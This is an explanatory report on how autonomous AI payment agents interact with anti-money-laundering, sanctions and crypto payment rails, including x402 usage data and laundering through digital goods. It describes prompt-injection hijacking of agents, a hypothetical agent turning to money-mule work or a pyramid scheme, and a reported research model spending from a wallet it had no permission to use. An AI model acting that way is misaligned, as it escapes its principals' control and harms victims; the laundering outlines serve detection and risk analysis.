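# Financial crime risks from autonomous AI agents that transact and hold assets

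## Money laundering, sanctions and the checks that assume a human customer

An autonomous financial agent is software, driven by a language model, that holds money or payment credentials and makes payments without a person approving each one. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Payment networks, online shops and software firms are experimenting with agents that shop, buy data, pay for computing power or trade. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes adoption as early and still limited. These agents matter to financial crime law because it works mainly by requiring businesses to know their customers, and its drafters assumed those customers would be people, or companies owned or controlled by people.

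### Money laundering

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. Laundering therefore requires an earlier crime that produced the money, such as a drug sale, fraud or theft, which lawyers call the predicate offence. The UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking adds a mental element: the launderer must know that the property comes from an offence, and must convert or transfer it to hide its origin or to help someone escape the consequences.

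Textbooks divide money laundering into placement, layering and integration. Placement moves the money away from direct association with the crime, layering disguises the trail, and integration, in the words of a UNODC teaching module, makes the money available again "from what seem to be legitimate sources".

A drug dealer can launder cash through money mules, people who lend a launderer their names and bank accounts. In an example from UNODC, the mules pay the cash into their accounts in small amounts, then send it to a shell company, one with no real business, as payment for services. If the shell company then pays the dealer a consultant's salary, the dealer has an income to show a mortgage lender, and the money is integrated. The scheme leaves a trail of small cash deposits by people with no obvious reason to have the cash, followed by transfers that all go to a firm without staff or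 premises. UNODC uses the case to illustrate that the stages blur, since the mules do the placement and the layering more or less in one go. ICAS's *AML Awareness* (2019), a guide from a Scottish accountants' body, describes a more ordinary method, adding criminal cash to the takings of a car wash or a tanning salon, where costs hardly vary with the number of customers and so are a poor guide to how many there were.

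Nobody knows how much money is laundered each year. UNODC's widely cited estimate is 2 to 5% of world output, or $800 billion to $2 trillion a year, though UNODC itself hedges it. The percentages and dollar amounts match only if world output is about $40 trillion, well under half of today's, so at least the dollar range is badly out of date.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. Laundered money usually returns to the person who made it, whereas terrorist money goes towards an attack and may have come from honest wages or charitable gifts.

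### Sanctions

Sanctions prohibit dealings with particular people, organisations, governments or places. A payment to a sanctioned person breaches sanctions even if the money was earned lawfully.

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions programmes. Some block everything a named person owns, while others forbid only certain kinds of transaction. The main blocking list is the List of Specially Designated Nationals. US persons (roughly, US citizens, residents and companies) generally may not deal with anyone on it. Anyone holding a listed person's property within US jurisdiction must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The listed person still owns the frozen property but cannot sell, move or spend it.

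Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is not on the sanctions list. Anyone paying a new supplier therefore has to find out who owns it, as well as check its name against the list.

### From international standard to national law

These duties come from national laws based on standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The current Recommendations, published in FATF (2012) and last amended in June 2026, do not bind banks directly. Over 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to implementing them in ways that suit their own legal systems, and FATF assesses whether they have done so and whether the resulting measures work. A bad assessment can put a country on FATF's public lists of high-risk and monitored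 jurisdictions, which give FATF most of its leverage.

The leverage has worked slowly for crypto-assets. FATF extended its standards to them in October 2018. By April 2026, assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on the relevant Recommendation and found one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant (FATF, 2026).

### What banks and exchanges have to do

"Know your customer" (KYC) duties start before an account opens. An obliged entity (a business with legal anti-money-laundering (AML) duties, such as a bank or a crypto exchange) must identify the customer, verify the identity against reliable and independent documents or data, and understand what the customer does and where the money comes from. If the customer is a company, the obliged entity must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it.

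Transaction monitoring then continues for as long as the account is open. Software compares payments with the customer's profile and with patterns that investigators consider suspicious, and refers unusual payments to staff. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 horizon scan, gives typical examples of these patterns: coordinated activity across accounts, rapid payments to newly opened accounts, withdrawals immediately after deposits, an IP address that does not fit the customer's profile, and one device used by supposedly separate parties.

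If the staff cannot explain a payment, the obliged entity files a suspicious activity report (FATF says "suspicious transaction report") with the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses these reports for investigators. The report records a suspicion and is not proof by itself, and the entity may not tip off the customer. France supplied a typical case for FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). A crypto company received money from online casinos, which was quickly converted into dollar-pegged tokens for no evident economic reason, then converted into ordinary money and sent to several bank accounts. The gambling also seemed inconsistent with the customers' profiles or declared funds. The company reported the activity to Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit.

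When money moves from one obliged entity to another, the Travel Rule requires them to obtain, hold and pass on identifying details of the payer and payee with the transfer, so that each entity knows who is at the other end. Banks have long followed a version of this rule, and FATF has extended it to crypto-assets. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions reported that they had passed Travel Rule legislation, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any supervisory action under it. FATF did not verify these responses.

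### Some blockchain terms

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and anyone can read every transfer on a public one. An address is a place on the ledger that can receive funds, like an account number without a name. A private key is the secret number that authorises spending from an address. The network checks only for the key, so any person or program that has it can spend the funds.

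A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, that is meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to its code. Stablecoins often use smart contracts, and FATF notes that issuers can write these contracts to stop a given address from using their stablecoin at all. An exchange is a business that swaps crypto-assets for ordinary money or for each other. FATF calls exchanges and other businesses that transfer or keep crypto-assets for customers virtual asset service providers (VASPs).

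A mixer pools the coins of many users and pays out different ones, which obscures who paid whom. A cross-chain bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, so investigators have to continue tracing it on a second ledger. North Korean hackers used both after a theft of nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025, and FATF reports that they also spread the money over more than 125,000 wallets on the Ethereum blockchain. Tracing money moved this way takes work, but deposits into mixers and bridges stay on public record.

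Some wallets are run by a regulated company that keeps the keys, while users of self-hosted wallets keep their own. When one self-hosted wallet pays another, there is no obliged entity in between to check identities, send Travel Rule data or report suspicions. FATF calls this a structural gap, and 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers rated it high.

### What counts as an autonomous financial agent

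People use the word "agent" for almost anything with a chat window. The most careful definition for present purposes is in a survey of the security of agent commerce from April 2026, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Their agent runs on one or more large language models and meets four conditions:

1. It maintains a persistent state that includes financial assets or means of payment.
2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
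3. It does not need human approval for each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems such as payment networks, blockchains, exchanges and other agents.

The assets can be crypto, but a balance with a payment company or delegated use of somebody's card will do as well.

The second and third conditions decide most cases. A conventional trading bot falls outside the definition because, although it trades unsupervised, it follows rules that a programmer fixed beforehand, and its code shows how it will respond when a price moves. An assistant that finds a flight, fills in the form and waits for its user to press "pay" may reason as freely as any agent, but it is excluded because a person still makes the payment. Chatbots that only give financial advice are also excluded.

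The boundary is less clear than the list suggests, however. Mao and colleagues also grade autonomy from 0 (advice only) to 3 (a person sets goals and constraints and the agent does the rest). At level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. Most of its payments go through without individual approval, so on a literal reading it meets the third condition, although the survey mainly concerns levels 2 and 3. For financial crime, it is probably most useful to know how much the agent decides for itself, especially whom it pays, and a single setting can change that.

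### Where the checks assume a person

The assumption of a human customer is plainest in account opening. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks rely on passports, addresses and, increasingly, a live view of the customer's face. A consultation draft from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, would require firms to collect the nationality and place of birth of every customer who is a natural person, and software has neither. In practice, an agent either uses its principal's account, where the bank has checked the principal but may not know the agent exists, or uses a self-hosted wallet, where nobody has checked anyone's identity. These checks are already under strain even for human customers. FATF describes criminals opening bank accounts with identities assembled from stolen documents, and getting past facial recognition with deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate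 real people.

Payment checks are designed for a person who acts at the moment of payment, by typing a code, touching a phone or signing. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment regimes require each payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognised agent. An account holder who tells a piece of software to keep the office supplied within a budget has given a kind of instruction, but not one that corresponds to a particular payment to a particular wholesaler.

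Standing orders and direct debits have paid bills automatically for decades, which shows that the law does not require a human act for every payment. But a standing order fixes the payee in advance, and usually the amount, whereas an agent may choose both, and may choose differently on another day given the same instruction.

Monitoring is the least obvious case and perhaps the most awkward. Davidovic and Tourpe write that fraud models rely on human behavioural patterns and become ineffective when agents initiate the payments. They offer no measurements, and the claim is probably too strong for some checks, because comparing a payee with a sanctions list works the same whether a person or an agent ordered the payment. The worry seems right for behavioural checks. An agent making legitimate payments from a rented server could easily pay new accounts within seconds, at four in the morning,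 from an internet address far from its principal and a machine shared with other people's agents. These traits make up a good part of FATF's list of warning signs, so banks could flag legitimate payments as suspicious. If banks loosen their thresholds to let such agents through, they also loosen them for criminals.

### Three routes into financial crime

Criminals can use their own AI agents to commit financial crimes. FATF describes a scenario in which a professional launderer's agents make purchases, deposits and small payments across a series of accounts, some under false or borrowed identities. These agents replace labour that launderers already hire, and they should leave much the same traces, such as coordinated timing and shared devices. FATF says several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not say which, and it lists the fully automated laundering operation among potential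 risks. In its 2026 update, a year later, the investigated AI cases involve fake profiles and deepfake job interviews that led to thefts of more than $1 million, while AI agents appear in a sentence about what criminals "may" do.

Other agents have honest principals and go wrong through error or hijacking. For example, an agent can pay a supplier that is half owned by a sanctioned person because it checked the supplier's name against the sanctions list but didn't check who owned the supplier. Language models also produce false statements that sound confident, and an agent that acts on one can send money to the wrong place. The usual hijacking technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent will read, and the agent mistakes them for its principal's. Mao and colleagues also describe malicious integrations, which are add-on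 tools that drain the wallet of any agent that uses them. In either kind of hijacking, the principal may be the victim of a theft but appear in the bank's records as the person who sent the money.

The remaining route is the agent's own pursuit of a goal, without a criminal principal, an attacker or a mistake about the facts. A principal might tell an agent to earn enough to cover its running costs, and the agent could become a money mule, passing on payments for strangers at a commission, simply because that is the best-paid work it finds. Davidovic and Tourpe list drift from original objectives as a risk of agents, but they treat it as a danger to consumers and cite no crime that resulted from it. The 1988 convention's definition of laundering fits this route worst, because it requires someone who knows that the property came from an offence, and here the principal may know nothing about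 it.

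## How an agent holds and spends money

Who can stop an agent's payment depends mostly on who controls the key or credential that authorises it, and on who issued the money. A bank can block a payment that an agent makes with its principal's bank card, and can sometimes refund it. If the agent pays in crypto-assets with its own key, there may be no third party that can do either.

### Five ways to give an agent money

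In the most familiar arrangement, the agent pays with a tokenised credential, which stands in for the principal's card or account number and which the issuer can restrict or cancel. The bank and the card network see each payment, the bank can decline it, and the cardholder can dispute it afterwards (a chargeback). Visa and the data firm Artemis, in *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* (2026), expect agents to use cards for ordinary-sized consumer purchases, such as flights. Visa is less sure about disputes, because chargeback rules are designed for one clear order placed at human speed, and an agent that buys thousands of times an hour may leave no such order to identify. Fixed card fees also make cards impractical for payments of a few cents.

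In a hosted wallet, a company keeps the private keys and the agent sends it payment requests. The company can refuse a request or freeze the balance, but it cannot reverse a transfer once the blockchain has recorded it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025), a position paper since revised, counts such companies among the few points of control in crypto. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting companies often fund many customers' agents from one treasury, so unrelated customers can look like a single operation to outsiders reading the ledger.

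With a self-hosted wallet, the agent's own software can use the key. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, works this way. According to Mao and colleagues, the language model either controls the key directly or has delegated authority to sign. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents often need their users' private keys, which makes the agents worth attacking. Keys can also be copied, so a principal who deletes a misbehaving agent cannot be sure that this ends its access to the money.

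A smart-contract account releases funds only if a payment satisfies the rules in its code, which might cap the amount or require a second signature from a person. These rules still apply even if an attacker has fooled the language model. But the contract checks only what its code covers, so a rule that permits payments to a supplier will still permit them after OFAC adds the supplier to its sanctions list, unless somebody updates the rule.

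The last arrangement uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Xu (2026) explains in *The Agent Economy* that an agent running in one can prove that its code is as expected, that the hardware is genuine and that its keys have not leaked. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, an agent framework, and Oasis, a blockchain network built on such hardware, that lets developers deploy agents this way. Users like this arrangement because the developer cannot take the funds. It is a problem for courts, however, because there may be nobody who has the key and can hand it over. Whoever hosts the machine can still switch it off, but on a decentralised network another machine may be able to run the same agent.

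The table assumes that the last four arrangements pay on a public blockchain.

| Arrangement | Who sees the payment | Who can refuse it | Who can reverse it | Who can freeze the funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card or bank credential | Bank, payment network, payee | Bank or network | Bank, through a dispute or recall, within limits | Bank |
| Wallet hosted by a company | The company; anyone, once it is on the ledger | The company | Nobody, once it is on the ledger | The company; the issuer, if the asset is a stablecoin |
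| Self-hosted wallet | Anyone, but by address and not by name | Whoever controls the agent's software | Nobody | The issuer, if a stablecoin |
| Smart-contract account | Anyone, by address | The contract's rules; any required co-signer | Nobody | Anyone the contract allows to pause it; the issuer, if a stablecoin |
| Agent in protected hardware | Anyone, by address | The agent's own code | Nobody | The issuer, if a stablecoin |

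A payee can choose to send money back, and a contract can hold a payment in escrow until the buyer is satisfied, but neither offers much protection against theft.

### An x402 payment, step by step

x402 is a protocol for paying for online services with stablecoins. Its name comes from a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025. Before an agent can use it, a developer puts stablecoins in the agent's wallet, typically USDC, a dollar token issued by the company Circle.

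Suppose the agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, and Ling and colleagues describe the sequence in much the same way:

1. The agent requests the forecast from a server, as a browser would request a page.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC to that address, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
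4. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the sale, verifies the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the forecast.

No person reviews anything between the signature and the transfer, and Hodge notes that this leaves no place for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue. The ledger shows the facilitator as the sender of the transaction, so an analyst has to recover the real payer from the signed authorisation. The ledger also contains nothing about a forecast, because steps 1, 2 and 5 happen off the blockchain.

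An agent that pays through x402 from a self-hosted wallet does not need a bank, but it still depends on at least two other businesses. A facilitator can decline to relay its payments, and Circle can freeze its USDC. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, but the largest relayed nearly 64% of the x402 payments there.

A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks, by Visa's count. One of its options may make investigations harder. Mao and colleagues explain that an agent can lock up a sum once and then pay with signed vouchers off the blockchain, so individual purchases need not appear on the ledger.

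### How much of the traffic is real

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and around 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days. The repeat deposits may be a sign that developers are funding ongoing work, as Grigera Naón suggests, but an operator using many wallets to inflate the count would also spend quickly and keep topping them up.

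Ling and colleagues looked for such fleets in 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster of wallets. In 21% of the payments, which carried 54% of the total value, it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64% of payments passed between wallets that seemed to be linked, usually because one source had funded them all. The remaining 15% reached an address outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

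Some of the payment patterns do not look like purchases. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. In another cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Such payments cost the operator almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce the entire payment count for about $356,000 in fees, all paid by the facilitators.

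Trade between linked wallets can be real. A hosting company that moves money between its customers' agents would look similar, and those customers might be buying real services. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount they could trace to services in x402's main public catalogue. The upper figure is about a hundred times as large, and blockchain data alone cannot narrow the gap.

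Real commerce need not involve an agent either, since any script can make an x402 payment. Hodge tried to separate agent payments from script payments, starting with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million, about half the total. Under Hodge's two tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. Both tests look for payers whose amounts vary, assuming that an agent shops around while a script repeats the same purchase. Hodge admits that this may miss agents with a single repetitive job, so the true figure could be higher.

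Artemis's figures are also well below those in the headlines. According to Visa, about $15.0 million in payments remained from x402's launch to 21 April 2026 after Artemis removed the test and artificial activity it had identified. That is 14 cents a payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classed 64% of payments between November 2025 and early February 2026 as artificial, with a peak of 90% on one day. Some of the excess is innocent, and a report republished by the crypto exchange MEXC says Artemis attributed much of a one-day burst of 3.8 million payments to infrastructure testing and experiments. Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum* notes that estimates for even a single 30-day period have ranged from $1.6 million to $24 million.

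The protocol works and developers use it, but most of its payments are probably not trade, and agents account for a small part of the trade. This limits how useful x402 currently is to a launderer. Even the unfiltered total averages little more than $3 million a month, so anyone who moved a few million dollars a month through it would roughly double that total and be fairly easy to notice. Small sums would be harder to notice. Hodge observes that these payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold, so controls designed for human payments suit them poorly.

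These figures exclude agents' card transactions and ordinary crypto transfers outside x402. One mistaken transfer in February 2026 was worth more on paper than all the x402 commerce that passes Hodge's stricter test.

### Two transfers that nobody could undo

Lobstar Wilde was an agent owned by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, who built it on OpenClaw and gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly as a joke or a bet) in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash says the agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged on X.

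Its session then crashed because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. The agent recovered the habit from them, but not the fact that it already held 52 million tokens. When a user asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) for an uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 of the memecoin and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

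The tokens were worth about $450,000 on paper. The recipient reportedly sold them for around $40,000, and SolanaFloor, a crypto news site, suggests there were too few buyers to get more. In the CoinDesk report *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, Godbole (2026) describes a 32% jump in the memecoin's price after the transfer and speculation that the whole episode was a publicity stunt. Marino and Juels, who use the case as an example, wrongly attribute that jump to SOL. Pash denies that there was a hack or a prompt injection, though the explanation of what the agent had forgotten relies on Pash's account. The attention generated trading fees for the wallet, which Pash says brought its balance to over $300,000 by the end of the day.

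The transfer was valid on the blockchain because the right key had signed it. Only the recipient could have made up the loss, and the recipient had already sold what the agent sent. Paying by card might not have protected Pash either. A cardholder can dispute a payment made by a thief, but Pash had authorised the agent to give money away, and it gave the money to the person it intended. A bank might have held an unusually large transfer for a few hours and asked Pash about it.

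Marino and Juels also cite AIxbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets, which sent about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, to an attacker on 18 March 2025. They call this a command injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into a system. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) mentioned command injection only as a possibility, and no detailed technical account existed at the time. The agent's maintainer said that the attacker had gained access to its dashboard, where two malicious replies prompted the transfer, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". If so, the theft was more like using a stolen password than tricking a language model. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys to new servers, which protected the remaining funds but could not recover the 55 ether.

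### Does crypto create new kinds of AI harm?

Marino and Juels see such episodes as early evidence of "categorically new vectors of AI harm", which they say do not arise when agents use ordinary money. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government acts as an intermediary with the power to halt a payment. Immutability means that nobody can alter a recorded transaction or, in most cases, the code of a smart contract. Pseudonymity means that funds are tied to addresses, not names. Trustless transactions are deals that a smart contract enforces by itself. In an example from Xu, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the fee in a smart contract, which pays out when it receives proof that the work is done. The agents can therefore make the deal even though neither could sue the other.

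Marino and Juels derive three harms from these properties. In their example, a principal tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first harm, autonomy, comes from sovereignty and immutability. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep collecting from victims after someone has shut the agent down. The second, anonymity, comes from pseudonymity, since investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to this agent or even to tell that an AI was behind it. The third, automaticity, comes from trustless transactions. The agent could put its takings into a contract that offers a bounty for a crime, and strangers might accept because they could rely on the contract to pay without having to trust a criminal.

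Marino and Juels expect some agents to gain access to crypto on their own, so withholding a wallet may not be enough to prevent it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which an internal OpenAI research model spent test-network tokens of little value from a wallet it had no permission to use.

Marino and Juels list several objections to their own view, including that issuers can freeze stablecoins. Data on x402 make this objection stronger than they allow. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value settled in USDC, a stablecoin, so the money agents mostly spend there is much less sovereign than the argument assumes. Marino and Juels reply that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests that freezes have limits. But those limits may have more to do with how fast issuers learn of a crime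 than with any property of blockchains. Their argument applies far better to ether, the asset AIxbt lost, because ether has no issuer that could freeze it.

Another objection is that criminals must eventually convert their cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange, which can identify them. Marino and Juels answer that some exchanges check their customers poorly, and that people can increasingly spend stablecoins without an exchange. The second point seems more important for agents, because a human thief needs ordinary money for rent, whereas an agent could spend stolen stablecoins directly on data or computing power, from sellers who generally have no duty to identify their customers. For now, an agent would find little to buy through x402. Ling and colleagues found that only 249 of the 811 payment addresses behind the services in the main catalogue on Base had ever received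 at least $10.

Public ledgers partly weaken the anonymity claim. Ling and colleagues used public records to reconstruct whole networks of wallets and trace some of the money to the last cent, which an outsider could not do with bank accounts. They could not tell which payments came from agents, and Hodge could not do so precisely. Investigators might therefore be able to trace the proceeds of the imaginary pyramid scheme, but they would need other evidence to find out that an AI had launched it.

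One objection is that these are familiar crypto harms with a new executor. Marino and Juels respond that agents differ because they operate at scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them and may develop dangerous capabilities. The Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt transfers do not really support the word "categorically", because people sent crypto to the wrong address, and lost it to thieves with stolen credentials, long before agents had wallets. The hypothetical pyramid scheme is a better case. A contract written by a human fraudster is just as hard to delete, but the police can arrest the fraudster and seize that person's keys and computers. If an agent devised the fraud unprompted and ran in protected hardware, the police might find a principal who had intended no crime and had no key to surrender.

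## Laundering through digital goods that agents make, price and sell

Someone can disguise criminal money as sales income by selling a product and secretly using the money to buy it. Digital goods such as image packs, e-books, songs and game items suit this well. Each extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so a digital shop's costs reveal even less about its customer numbers than a car wash's do. Nothing is shipped, so there are no warehouse, freight or customs records to contradict the seller's account. Unlike copper, these goods often have no market price, and it is hard to prove that a pack of fantasy landscapes isn't worth $450 to somebody. The platform records each sale and pays the seller, who then has a statement of earnings to show a bank or tax office.

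This scheme resembles trade-based laundering, an older method in which the parties invoice goods at false prices. In a hypothetical case, an exporter ships machine parts worth $100,000 and invoices them at $180,000. If the importer pays in full, $80,000 of criminal money can cross the border as part of the payment. Underpricing moves value in the opposite direction, because the importer can resell the goods for more than they cost. Investigators can open the container, ask the shipping line what it carried and compare the price with other customs declarations. Of these checks, only the price comparison is possible for a digital good, and it is weaker. But a marketplace may have logs of who opened the file and on which device, a kind of record that shipping lines don't keep.

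### A sale with the same person at both ends

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Illicit Finance Risk Assessment of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2024) calls the basic method "self-laundering". A non-fungible token (NFT) is a unique token on a blockchain, often linked to a picture, that people trade as a collectible. The criminal buys an NFT with illicit funds and sells it to another wallet they control, which creates a record of a sale. A later sale to an unwitting buyer brings in money with no link to the crime. The purchasing agents in FATF's laundering scenario could do the buying, although neither document describes an agent that makes, prices and sells the goods.

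Such a scheme needs a seller, a buyer, a platform and a payout. For the seller, an agent could create as many different products as the scheme requires and write a plausible listing for each. This variety would avoid repeated sales of one item, which stand out. However, the shop may still attract attention if one person appears to publish thousands of similar files in a week.

The buyers are accounts that the seller controls. An agent could run many of them at once and vary what they buy, which would otherwise take many people. Someone must still move criminal funds into each account, a separate job that launderers usually give to money mules.

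The platform supplies a record of the sale and takes a fee. An agent could change prices constantly so that a $450 sale looks like a result of supply and demand. Many honest sellers use repricing software, so frequent price changes aren't suspicious in themselves. But an honest seller who raised prices thirtyfold would expect to lose customers, while the sales log would show the launderer's customers buying as before.

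An agent helps least with the payout. A bank will want an identified account holder, who is an obvious starting point for investigators. A payout in stablecoins to a self-hosted wallet avoids the bank, but the seller then lacks the bank record that the scheme was meant to create to make the money look legitimate. The agent removes most of the labour of making and selling the goods, but the scheme still depends on funded buyers and a credible recipient.

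The sums are simple. In this invented example, a shop sells 200 image packs at $450 each, all to buyers whom the seller controls:

- The buyers spend 200 × $450 = $90,000 of criminal money.
- The platform keeps 10%, or $9,000.
- The seller receives $81,000, which looks like income from sales.

The fee is what the laundering costs, before any tax the seller pays to keep up appearances. Now suppose that comparable packs sell for $15. An honest seller would need 6,000 customers to take in $90,000, and 6,000 strangers would normally leave a good deal of evidence behind, such as reviews, refund requests and visits from search engines. An investigator looking at the 200 sales might instead find:

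- buyers whose money comes from a common source, or whose accounts share devices and opening dates
- prices far above those of comparable goods, with hardly any sales to outsiders
- purchases that nobody downloaded, opened or used
- buyers who spend heavily with this seller and nowhere else
- payouts that leave the seller's account soon after they arrive, perhaps towards the people who funded the buyers
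- earnings out of proportion to the seller's advertising, reputation or earlier work

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A company might buy image packs for its whole staff out of one budget, and people often buy e-books they never open. Several together are harder to explain. An agent may also leave evidence that a human accomplice would not, because its instructions, drafts and purchase decisions can survive in logs.

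### Invoices for work that nobody did

A service can be harder to inspect than a file because it may leave nothing to look at. In one of FATF's scenarios, criminals use generative and agentic AI to produce the paperwork for a layering scheme, including invoices for professional services that nobody performed. The invoices give a bank or an auditor a reason for each transfer of fraud proceeds by making it look like a fee. FATF adds that the same tools could support false trade by producing websites and product catalogues for suppliers that don't exist, shipping documents, and emails between invented people.

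False invoices predate AI, and the shell company in UNODC's drug-dealing example already took payment for imaginary services. AI mainly makes the supporting evidence easier to fabricate. A forger who once produced a single invoice can now produce the contract, the progress reports and six months of correspondence, all with matching names and dates. A real consultancy also has staff, tax filings and clients who remember the work. These are harder to fake than consistent documents, and an investigator can ask for all of them.

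In FATF's example of a successful check, a bank noticed abnormal volumes, timings and amounts in a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's anti-counterfeiting software found that their background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank came to suspect the business was fictitious. FATF does not say that AI made the photographs, or that the invoice scenario comes from a real case.

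### What has happened with NFTs

Researchers have documented a great deal of self-dealing in NFTs, but most of it is probably wash trading, in which the same person or group is on both sides of a trade, rather than laundering. The US derivatives regulator defines wash trading as creating the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) found it in 5.66% of NFT collections on Ethereum up to January 2022, with about $3.4 billion in artificial volume. The paper examined two ways to profit from wash trading, neither of which requires criminal money: inflating an NFT's price and collecting the reward tokens that some marketplaces gave their users.

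Wash traders and launderers also have different aims, since wash traders want other people to notice the volume and launderers want a record that looks too ordinary to examine. The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists wash trading under investment fraud and scams. It cites a study that linked 58% of Ethereum-based NFT trades in 2022 to the practice, a figure that should not be read as an estimate of laundering.

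The Treasury found that criminals launder money with NFTs, often alongside other techniques. It had few cases to study, partly because courts take years to decide them, and it warned that the small number does not necessarily reflect the risk. It also found that most laundering still uses ordinary money.

The cases it describes are mostly frauds. In 2023, prosecutors charged Aurelien Michel with taking more than $2.9 million from buyers of "Mutant Ape Planet" NFTs by falsely promising rewards. In 2022, they charged Le Anh Tuan over the "Baller Ape Club", whose organisers allegedly deleted the project's website and kept about $2.6 million. His charges included conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit international money laundering. In both cases, the sellers allegedly used the NFTs to defraud real buyers.

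The case of Nathaniel Chastain, a former product manager at the NFT marketplace OpenSea, is closer to a laundering precedent. Prosecutors said Chastain bought NFTs before OpenSea featured them on its homepage, then hid the profits by moving funds through new Ethereum accounts. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and money laundering, and a judge sentenced him to three months in prison in August 2023. An appeals court vacated the convictions in 2025. Even on the prosecution's account, Chastain hid profits from insider trading and did not stage sales to explain money from another crime.

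NFTs have also become a less convenient place to hide large sums. By one count that the Treasury cites, monthly trading on Ethereum marketplaces, after filtering out wash trades, fell from $5.36 billion in January 2022 to just over $240 million in September 2023. It had recovered to nearly $800 million by March 2024.

### Game items, books and songs

In October 2019, the games company Valve stopped players from reselling newly bought keys that open boxes of random items in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Valve said fraud networks were using the keys to cash out their gains, and that it believed nearly all the keys traded or sold on its marketplace came from fraud. This is laundering, but unlike in the image-pack scheme, the final buyers could be genuine players who wanted a key. Valve gave no total and announced no prosecutions.

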